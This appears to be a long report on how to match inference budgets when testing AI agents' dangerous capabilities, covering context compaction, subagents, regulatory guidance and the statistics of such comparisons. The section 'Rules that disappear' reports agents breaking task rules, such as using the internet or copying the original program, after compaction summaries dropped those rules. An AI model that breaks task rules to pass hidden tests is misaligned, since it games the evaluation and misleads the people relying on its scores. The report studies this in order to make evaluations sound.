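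The compaction threshold also affects how many calls a token budget covers. The prompt from earlier sections starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call. If each compaction cuts it back to 15,000 and the cap counts all input, 50 million tokens cover about 530 calls with a threshold of 180,000 tokens and about 950 with a threshold of 90,000. However, the agent may use many of the extra calls to recover information lost in compaction. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls as runs without it, and the provider's cache did not help with the rewritten prompts.

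### Continuing past a full window

Two studies each ran the same model with and without compaction. Li and colleagues used software and command-line tasks, with context windows of 64,000 tokens for GLM-4.7-Flash and 80,000 for GLM-4.5-Air. The harness could compact up to three times, giving an agent at most four windows' worth of tokens. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had agents speed up GPU programs from the KernelBench benchmark, where a run can exceed a million tokens.

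| Model and benchmark | Stops when the window is full | Compacts and continues |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.7, KernelBench, up to 200 steps | 1.30 times as fast | 2.23 times as fast |
| Kimi K2.6, KernelBench, up to 200 steps | 1.51 times as fast | 1.87 times as fast |

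The clearest gains are on KernelBench. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before the step limit, typically after about 99 of the 200 steps. With compaction and 400 steps, the model's programs ran 3.58 times as fast as the originals. An evaluator who saw only the runs without compaction could easily have blamed the model for a limit in the harness.

The differences for the GLM models are small, and repeated runs varied by one to three points. GLM-4.5-Air did about as well on SWE-bench Verified with an 80,000-token window and compaction (59.8%) as with a 160,000-token window and no compaction (59.5%), so a larger window can replace compaction on tasks of this length.

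Turning on compaction can also lower a model's score. Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash on software tasks without compaction, which raised its SWE-bench score to 52.5%, but the score fell to 48.2% when they turned compaction on for the test. A version trained with compaction scored 56.0%. A model that has learned to work with one product's compaction may therefore do worse in a research harness that compacts differently.

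Compaction may help even before the window fills, because it clears out old searches and failed attempts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a small coding model to choose when to compact. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 39.6% with a 256,000-token window that no run came close to filling. The training also improved the model's coding, so compaction doesn't account for the whole gain. But the trained model did worse when the harness didn't carry out its compaction calls, especially under tight cost limits. Before this training, compacting the model's context at a fixed 16,000 tokens lowered its score to 28.8%.

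### Thresholds and methods

Salle and colleagues changed only how the OpenCode harness compacted context. They used three benchmarks of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test.

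Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, so the repeated summaries seem to have hurt its score little. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to the threshold on PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up. Its score hardly changed on ProgramBench, and its PostTrainBench results varied too much to tell whether the threshold mattered.

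These comparisons rest on few runs. Salle and colleagues used three papers and two programs, with two runs per task for each setting, and counted only runs that produced a valid submission. For the two models with large windows, the highest compaction threshold was only 38% of the window, far below where most harnesses compact.

They also compared five methods at the lowest threshold:

| Method | What happens to the old history | PaperBench score compared with plain self-summary |
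|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The model summarises its own work | Baseline: 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Pruning | The harness also clears old tool output | About the same for every model |
| Saved copy | The harness also writes the full history to a file | About the same for two models; GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24 |
| No reasoning | The harness removes older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; the others held steady |
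| Small summariser | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; Opus 4.6 held steady |

No method clearly beat plain self-summary. Saving a full copy didn't help, even though the agent could look up anything it had lost. The results also differed by model, so an evaluator who has tested a compaction method on one model can't assume it suits another.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of a better compaction method. It keeps short tool results and a brief record of each tool call, drops long output and anything left from the previous compaction, and writes no summary. GLM 5.3 Flash, running in Claude Code, scored 76.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this method and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction. Both methods were set to keep the context to about 45,000 tokens. Scores with Claude Code's method varied by almost 4 points between runs, so chance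 may explain part of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, all the methods they compared scored within 2.6 points of each other.

A low compaction threshold can lower scores and raise costs. When Nguyen and colleagues had Terminus-2 summarise at 8,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 43% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 at $0.60 per task. With its full window and no compaction, it solved 59% at $0.40.

### Why benchmarks forgive compaction

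The tasks may explain why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost so little. In all three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the goal stays fixed, no user adds instructions, and the agent's work is saved on disk. After compaction, the agent can read its own files to see how far it has got. ProgramBench fits this explanation well. Nearly all the progress there is in the code, and even GPT-5.3-Codex did as well at low thresholds as at high ones.

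In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that leave their progress on disk with tasks that don't. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted a successful run of each a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the compressed history, with only as many actions as the successful run had left.

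The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve summarizers, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. The action limit probably accounts for some of the loss, because an agent that spent a few steps rereading files could run out of actions before finishing. Histories on the coding tasks were also short, about 9,000 tokens on average, so a product would not have compacted them.

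The results by task type are more informative than the average. On coding tasks, success rose from 64% after an early interruption to 86% after a late one, because more of the work was already in the files. On web searches, success fell from 53% to 35%, because the agent's findings existed only in the history. After early interruptions on coding tasks, the agent did no better with a summary (64%) than with the files alone (67%).

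Many security tasks fall between the two. A half-written exploit is on disk, but command output may be the agent's only record of which machines respond, which passwords failed and which weakness looked promising. An evaluator can reduce the loss of this information by telling the agent to keep notes in a file.

### How much depends on the summary

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7-Flash did all the coding and only the summariser changed. The agent solved 49.0% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The agent compacted its context only about once per run on average, so a single summary could make a difference of several percentage points.

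If an evaluator has a stronger model write the summaries, the result no longer reflects the tested model alone. It could still be a fair test of what an attacker could do, but only if the attacker would also have access to the stronger model.

Poor summaries also use up the budget. Chen and colleagues found that in failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. Runs in which the summary presented a guess as fact were more likely to end early with a wrong answer. A higher cap can help an agent that is repeating work, but not one that stops early because it treats the task as finished.

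### Rules that disappear

Compaction summaries can keep a task's goal but omit its rules. ProgramBench requires an original implementation and forbids copying the original program or using the internet. Salle and colleagues checked whether each summary still stated these three rules. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the harness instructed the model to preserve constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three in 80% of its summaries, and Opus 4.6 never did.

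The same thing happens in real use. In 44 recorded sessions between users and Claude Code, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Losing a rule during compaction could raise an agent's score. Without the rule against using the internet, for example, an agent might download the original source code and pass the hidden tests without showing that it can rebuild the program. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the number of compactions made little difference to the raw score. But when they scored every run that broke a rule as zero, runs with 32 or more compactions were 0.28 below the average for their tasks, compared with 0.03 below for runs with no compactions.

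Runs with many compactions are also longer and offer more chances to cheat, so this pattern doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, so compaction mostly can't have caused its violations. Salle and colleagues also compared the intervals between compactions. Agents broke the internet rule in 23 of 1,309 intervals when the summary had left the rule out and in 3 of 351 when the summary had kept it. The rate was about twice as high without the rule, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites another study in which agents used prohibited tools more often after compaction.

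The simplest protection is to exclude the task instructions from the history that compaction rewrites. The harnesses in *CompAct-Bench*, *CliffCompaction* and *AutoCompact* all keep the original task. An evaluator should also check long successful runs for broken rules, particularly if one program compacts and the other doesn't.

### How subagents use the budget

When a subagent finishes, only its report enters the main agent's history. *Delegent* (2026), a system built on Claude Code, tells the main agent to delegate testing and the search for relevant code, to ask for reports of at most 150 words, and to make the code changes itself.

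One subagent can lower total token use. Suppose the main agent must read 60,000 tokens of code to find one function, and then makes 50 more calls. If it reads the code itself, each of those calls resends the code, for a total of 3 million tokens. A subagent with a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens could read the same code over 20 calls and send about 770,000 tokens in all.

Spending multiplies when the main agent starts many subagents that each read the same code or do work that a single agent would have skipped. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that subagents accounted for 67% to 89% of the cost of Codex's runs on hard tasks, so the full cost was about three to nine times what the main agent spent. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Singularity-Bench* that subagents accounted for about two thirds of the cost of one run from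 a benchmark of AI development tasks.

A token cap on the main session doesn't count the tokens that subagents use. Suppose an evaluator limits a product's main agent to 4 million tokens, and the agent uses them all. It also starts three subagents, which use 4 million tokens each. The main session's log shows 4 million tokens, but the whole run has used 16 million.

An evaluator who thinks the budgets match might then give a research harness only 4 million tokens per task, which would make it look worse than the product even if the two were equally good. An equal time limit wouldn't fix this, because four agents working in parallel can use about four times as many tokens per hour as one.

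Counting every token solves this problem only if all the agents run on the same model. *Delegent* uses a small, cheap model for its subagents. If the subagents' tokens in the example cost a fifth as much as the main agent's, the whole run costs as much as 6.4 million of the main agent's tokens. A research harness that used 16 million tokens on the main agent's model would match the product in tokens but cost 2.5 times as much.

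### One agent against several at equal cost

The best-known case for using several agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The system's lead agent plans a web search and starts subagents to explore different directions at once. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found them by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

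But the system also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. It is therefore unclear whether a single agent would have done as well with the same budget.

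Subagents are also an alternative to compaction, because they keep the main history short. Moonshot's technical report on its Kimi K2.5 model compares the two as ways of handling long tasks. Salle and colleagues suggest testing subagents against the best compaction method in the same harness.

Multi-agent systems mostly lose their advantage when researchers hold the budget equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies with 516 multi-agent set-ups. On average, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single-agent baselines that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. The exception was work that agents could divide up, such as searching many places for information.

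In one of the nine studies, a majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after the agents debated. The vote also used fewer tokens. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time, so using them as the only baseline can mislead by making debate's higher accuracy look like a benefit of working together.

Two other experiments had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents did as well or better across three model families. The experiment did not equalize prompt tokens, which are usually most of a coding agent's tokens. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) instead equalized the number of model calls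 and found no clear advantage for the multi-agent team. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only tied with the single agent, and both scored 0.739.

One reason, according to *PACE*, is that when every agent starts with the same information, talking to each other can't add any, so the conversation is only another way to use compute. Agents that search different places, however, bring back different information. An agent that runs code also learns from the result, so these findings from question answering may not hold for software or security work.

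### Subagents in Codex

Lyu and colleagues tested subagents in Codex itself. The agents had to build whole programs or libraries and were scored on the share of hidden tests their code passed. In one set-up, an agent worked alone, and in the other, the main agent could run up to 20 subagents at once and decided how to use them. Each run ended when the agent declared the work finished or after four hours.

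On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the score by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

Subagents helped more on some hard tasks, often because the single agent had stopped too early. On a task to rebuild a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. The single agent had stopped once its own checks passed. When Lyu and colleagues told it to explore the original program thoroughly before starting and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, it passed 75% for a fraction of what the subagents cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without these instructions, and subagents added only 2 points.

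Most of the benefit on atlas therefore came from more checking, which a single agent can also do. A safety test that used the unprompted single agent would have badly understated what the model could do. Matching the token caps would not have fixed this, because the agent stopped on its own before reaching the cap.

Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks and made the agents work for up to 20 hours of agent time, so that neither set-up could stop early. Runs with subagents cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run. At these much larger budgets, the agents with subagents overtook the single agent late in the run, even at equal cost, unless they broke their own code.

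Part of the single agent's problem was its long history. It kept making small edits to the same code with little effect. When Lyu and colleagues handed its code to a series of new sessions, each with an empty conversation, progress was faster at first on all three tasks. Code organisation also seemed to matter. On a task to rebuild a program that displays differences between files, the single agent had put nearly everything in one file, and the agents with subagents finished clearly ahead at equal cost. Where the single agent had split its code into modules, the gap was small or reversed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three tasks and they were chosen because a single agent had done poorly on them.

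Subagents don't help every model. When Zhou and colleagues required agents to use them, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 7.31 to 10.32, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 9.70 to 2.09. An evaluator who wants the strongest result should therefore try each model both with and without subagents.

### What a simple harness can miss

Compaction makes no difference on tasks that fit comfortably in one context window. On longer tasks, a harness without it ends the run when the window fills, while the agent may still be making progress, as on KernelBench. Lewis's tests with very small windows showed the same effect on software repair. Evaluators can check for this by counting the failed runs that ended with a full window. If there are many, raising the token cap won't help, because the agent will still fill the window before reaching the cap.

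Adding compaction to the harness may not be enough to match the product. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse in METR's simple harness with automatic compaction than in METR's usual harness. The threshold that triggers compaction, the summary and the model's training all affect the result, so the evaluator should also run the product, with the compaction its developer designed for the model.

A harness without subagents is most likely to fall short on broad searches and under tight time limits. An attacker looking for a weak machine among hundreds could split up the search, much as Anthropic's system split the list of companies. Developing a single exploit is probably more like Lyu and colleagues' coding tasks, where each part depends on the others and one agent often does as well for the same money. These are guesses, since none of the studies comparing one agent with several used security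 tasks.

There is also little direct evidence about compaction and subagents as customers get them. Salle and colleagues ran their experiments in OpenCode. Nguyen and colleagues tested Claude Code's own compaction, but with another company's model and a much smaller context than usual. Lyu and colleagues used Codex's own subagents and saw similar patterns when they repeated part of the study with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. But they had to add a sentence to the prompt to get Codex to delegate, and they didn't test Claude Code's workflows with hundreds of subagents. These tests also had no user to repeat a lost instruction or tell the agent to keep checking.

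## How to match the budgets

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, US and international guidance on evaluations, and Anthropic's safety policy all leave the size of the inference budget to the evaluator, and none requires it to match the product's. An evaluator who wants a fair comparison, or a sound claim that a model can't do something, has to set the budget rules before the runs begin.

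### What the rules ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, comes closest to requiring that the budgets match, but signing it is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

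Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". They must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test the model as they expect people to use it, based on the products they plan to build with it and on known uses of similar models, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

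The appendix's wording on use context covers coding products fairly directly. A developer that sells a model inside a coding agent has to test it in an equivalent program, but the appendix gives no number of tokens, hours or attempts for the test. A developer could run the product's own program with a tenth of the inference budget that heavy users use and argue that it had complied. The wording on misuse actors makes this harder to defend, because an attacker's ability to draw out a model's capabilities plausibly includes having the money to run it for longer.

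The code also requires that evaluation teams have enough compute for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs", and that the safety margin allow for under-elicitation. If a larger inference budget or a new product seriously weakens the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer has to update its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer may therefore need to review the evaluation budget when the product changes, even if the budget matched the product at release.

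The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers the choice of harness, limits on tokens, time and cost, and the conditions for stopping a run, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Researchers at Princeton University, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), list the draft's design principles as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict because comparability favours equal budgets, external validity favours the product's usual budget, and performance optimisation favours the largest budget available.

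*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses part of this conflict. The network, which includes the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to score every model in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings for different models when the goal is to find out what a model can do. The same reasoning applies to budgets, although the guidance leaves evaluations of agents to other documents.

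The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no rule on elicitation or inference budgets, but an evaluator could derive budgets from its thresholds. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. One threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, a test of whether models fall short of this threshold should allow up to $10,000 per day of a researcher's work.

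Developers vary the budget in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against Appendix 3.2. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in security tests and pass@5 scores in weapons-related tests. In 2024, however, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

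### Setting the budget

The evaluator should first write down which user or attacker the test represents, because their resources determine the range of budgets to test. A lone criminal might spend $50 on a target before moving on to another, while a state might spend $50,000 on one target. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget results are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and high-budget results about misuse by well-resourced actors. The description should also state the attacker's deadline, whether the attacker can recognise a success, and whether a person will answer the agent's questions.

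When the same model runs in both programs, cost at a fixed price list is usually the best main unit. It counts cached input at its lower price and lets the evaluator add up usage by subagents that run on different models. But prices change, and a thief running a stolen model doesn't pay them. The evaluator should therefore also report cached input, uncached input, output, working time, model calls and attempts, so that readers can redo the comparison in another unit. If an attack has to succeed before the defenders react, time may be the better main unit.

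All spending on a task should count towards the same total. The table shows an invented example in which both agents spend $10:

| Spending on one task | Product agent | Research harness |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| Subagents | $3.50 | None |
| Compaction | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Abandoned attempts | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Selecting an attempt to submit | None | $0.60 |
| Total | $10.00 | $10.00 |

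Someone who checked only the main agents' logs would think the harness had spent 75% more than the product. The total should include tokens from any model that helps the agent choose its answer, but not from one that only grades the answer for the evaluator. McFadyen and colleagues leave their grader's tokens out of the budget for this reason.

A cap on the total budget does not equalise the smaller limits. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, for example, a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens in each call, however large the total budget was. Limits on reply length, command time or memory can also stop one program before the other. The evaluator should set each of these limits to the more generous of the two programs' values, and raise it further if it still stops many runs. Both agents should also be allowed the same number of submissions and receive the same feedback.

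### Running both agents

The International Network advises evaluators to tune their set-up on tasks other than those used for the final score. The research harness and the product should get similar amounts of tuning. An evaluator who spends three weeks improving the harness and an afternoon installing the product gives the harness an advantage that token counts don't measure. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model first, to check that the score is as expected.

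The evaluator then runs both agents on the same tasks at several shared budgets, such as $1, $4, $16 and $64 per task. Runs with a $64 cap can supply the scores at the smaller budgets if the agents work the same way under a lower cap. The evaluator can check this with a few separate runs at $4. If the agent can see how much budget remains, running every level separately is safer.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator also needs a rule for which problems justify a rerun. These might include provider outages, crashed containers, and rate limits that make an agent miss a time-sensitive step. To compare two harnesses fairly, someone who can't see the scores should apply the rule to successful and failed runs alike. Each rerun starts with a full budget, and the evaluator reports the cost of the broken run separately.

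When the claim is that a model can't do something, a genuine success counts even if the run later crashed. Otherwise, a developer who wants a model to look weak could remove successes by rerunning those runs. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a significantly lower score after reruns or exclusions as evidence of gaming.

The published results should include both success curves, the distribution of spending, the number of reruns and the product's version. They should also give the reason each run stopped: a correct answer, a wrong answer, giving up, a full context window, a refusal, a crash or the cap. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, developers have to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the cap stopped 20% of the runs, five random samples would miss all of them about a third of the time, so samples can't replace a full count.

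### How high to raise the cap

AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" to find out how large a budget a test needs. It looks for the point where extra tokens no longer extend a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks the model can solve. AISI reports reach separately from reliability, which is how consistently the model succeeds. A model whose reach has levelled off may still become more reliable with a larger budget.

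An evaluator can keep doubling the budget for unsolved runs until another doubling adds almost nothing. The slope measure described earlier treats a curve as flat if the last doubling added less than 0.3 percentage points. With one run on each of 233 tasks, a single success adds 0.43 points, so the curve counts as flat only if the last doubling produced no new successes.

Even that would not prove that the agent had reached its limit. Suppose 80 tasks are still unsolved and doubling the budget solves none of them. At 95% confidence, the chance that doubling the budget solves a given task could still be as high as 3.7%, or about three of the 80 tasks on average. The result is also weak evidence if the agents gave up before using the extra budget. The evaluator should resume those runs or change the instructions before treating the curve as flat.

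The evaluator has to repeat this check for each new model, partly because progress is uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a new model given the same budget may fail tasks that the old one solved.

For the hardest tasks, the evaluator may run out of money before the curve flattens. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but it still lists as an open question whether this can be done. Until there is a tested method, a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

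### Equal budgets or the product as shipped?

A developer might object that identical limits handicap an agent built for long or parallel work. Suppose a Claude Code workflow with 200 subagents has a cap of 4 million tokens. Each subagent gets at most 20,000 tokens on average. If its starting prompt is as long as the main agent's, which Liu and Han measured at 16,600 tokens, a single call could use up that share. An equal time limit would instead favor the workflow, because many subagents can work at once.

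No single limit suits every design, but this matters less if the evaluator runs two separate tests. An equal-budget test shows which harness achieves more with the same budget. An as-shipped test shows what users can get from the product with its subagents and other features switched on and whatever budget the product allows.

The two tests can give different results without contradicting each other. Suppose the product and the harness each solve 45 of 100 tasks at $10 per task. With its subagents, the product can spend $40 per task and solve 60, while the harness solves no more tasks with a larger budget. The equal-budget test shows that the harness is as good as the product at $10. The as-shipped test shows that the model can solve at least 15 more tasks than it solves in the harness.

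A claim that a model cannot do something needs the as-shipped test, because the claim is about what people can get the model to do. An attacker doesn't care whether the programs had equal budgets. The evaluator should use the highest settings the attacker could afford, not the defaults, and continue runs that stop early if the attacker could do the same.

For this purpose, the evaluator should make one change to the as-shipped test and run the product's program with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can block dangerous tasks. The EU code requires developers to give evaluation teams access to such a version.

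The equal-budget test is still useful for choosing a harness. If a research harness matches the product at the shared budgets, the evaluator has some reason to use it for longer runs, with fewer product runs as a check.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a 10-point difference, with one run per task in each program. Only the tasks that one program solves and the other fails show which program is better. Let f be the share of such tasks and d the true difference in success rates. To detect the difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

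n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²))² / d²

tasks. This is a slightly more exact version of the shortcut given earlier. If the agents disagree on 30% of tasks, f is 0.30 and d is 0.10, so

n = (1.074 + 0.452)² / 0.01 ≈ 233.

Typically, the better program would solve about 47 tasks that the other failed, and fail about 23 that the other solved.

With two runs per task, the evaluator needs 466 runs at each budget level, or $4,660 at an assumed $10 a run. Separate runs at four levels would cost $18,640 if the average stayed at $10. If each run cost $251, like Opus 4.7's run on gotree, one level would cost about $117,000. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 940 tasks, four times as many as detecting a 10-point difference.

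Security evaluators may not have that many tasks. With 71 tasks, the number in AISI's suite of short challenges, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. Evaluators also need tasks for tuning. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of tasks for the final test, so an evaluator who needs 233 for that test would have to begin with about 780 to 1,170. The network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than these percentages.

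Repeated runs help too. The Princeton researchers use five per task and argue that repeating runs should be a basic requirement. But five runs on each of 50 tasks still cover only 50 tasks, and an unusual selection can mislead the evaluator however many times the agents attempt each task. The analysis also has to treat repeated runs of the same task as related. NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which can do this, and reports that in many cases they measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

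### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an evaluator has only 50 tasks. The product solves nine that the harness fails, and the harness solves six that the product fails, so the product leads by 6 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the programs may not be equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in the harness's favour to 21 points in the product's, and a test with 50 tasks would miss a true 10-point gap about three times out of four.

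To show that the harness is good enough, the evaluator has to decide in advance how far it may fall behind the product. The harness passes if the whole confidence interval for the product's lead lies within that margin. If the two programs truly perform equally well but disagree on 30% of tasks, an 80% chance of passing requires about 235 tasks for a 10-point margin and 940 for a 5-point margin. If the product leads by 2 points on 235 tasks, with an interval from −5 to 9 points, the harness passes with a 10-point margin but not with a 5-point one.

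The margin should depend on the safety case. In the earlier invented example, the harness solved 42% of tasks and the human baseline was 50%. A 10-point margin would be too wide, because the product could score 52% and exceed the baseline. The margin would have to be below 8 points, which requires roughly 370 tasks or more.

Programs that pass such a test may still solve different tasks. If they have the same score but disagree on 30% of 233 tasks, each solves about 35 that the other fails, and all of these count against an inability claim.

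### Reading the result

If the harness stays within the margin at every shared budget and both curves are flat, the evaluator can reasonably use the harness in place of the product. Failures in both then support the claim that attackers with similar resources couldn't get the model to do the task. For the few tasks that matter most, the evaluator should make many more attempts. Ruling out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, which would cost $290 at $10 a run.

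Both programs could still share a weakness, such as a missing tool. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. If that team succeeds, the level at which the two curves flattened was not the model's limit.

If the harness scores higher than the product, the evaluator should keep the harness and use its result. An attacker could build a similar harness, so the product's lower score is not reassuring. The evaluator should still count tasks solved only in the product.

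If the harness trails the product by more than the margin, its failures can't support a claim that the model is unable to do the tasks. The evaluator should start with the tasks that only the product solved and look at why the harness stopped on each one. If the context window filled up, the harness may need compaction. If it submitted too early, it may need better instructions, and if it used its tools badly, the product's tools may be worth copying. After fixing these problems on the tuning tasks, the evaluator should repeat the comparison on new ones. In the meantime, the product's score is the better lower bound on what the model can do.

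An interval that extends beyond the margin but also includes zero is inconclusive. The evaluator can run more tasks, or use the product alongside the harness in the safety test. An inconclusive result doesn't justify a developer's relying on the harness alone.

If both agents are still improving at the cap, their comparison is valid for the budgets tested, but neither score shows the model's limit. The evaluator can raise the cap or narrow the claim to attackers who can't spend more than it. A finding that the model failed with up to $64 per task may help rule out success by a lone criminal with a small budget, but it is little help in ruling out success by the team with millions of dollars described in Anthropic's weapons threshold. If the developer needs to rule that out and the evaluator can't afford a higher cap, the safety case has to rest on safeguards or some other argument instead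 of the model's inability.
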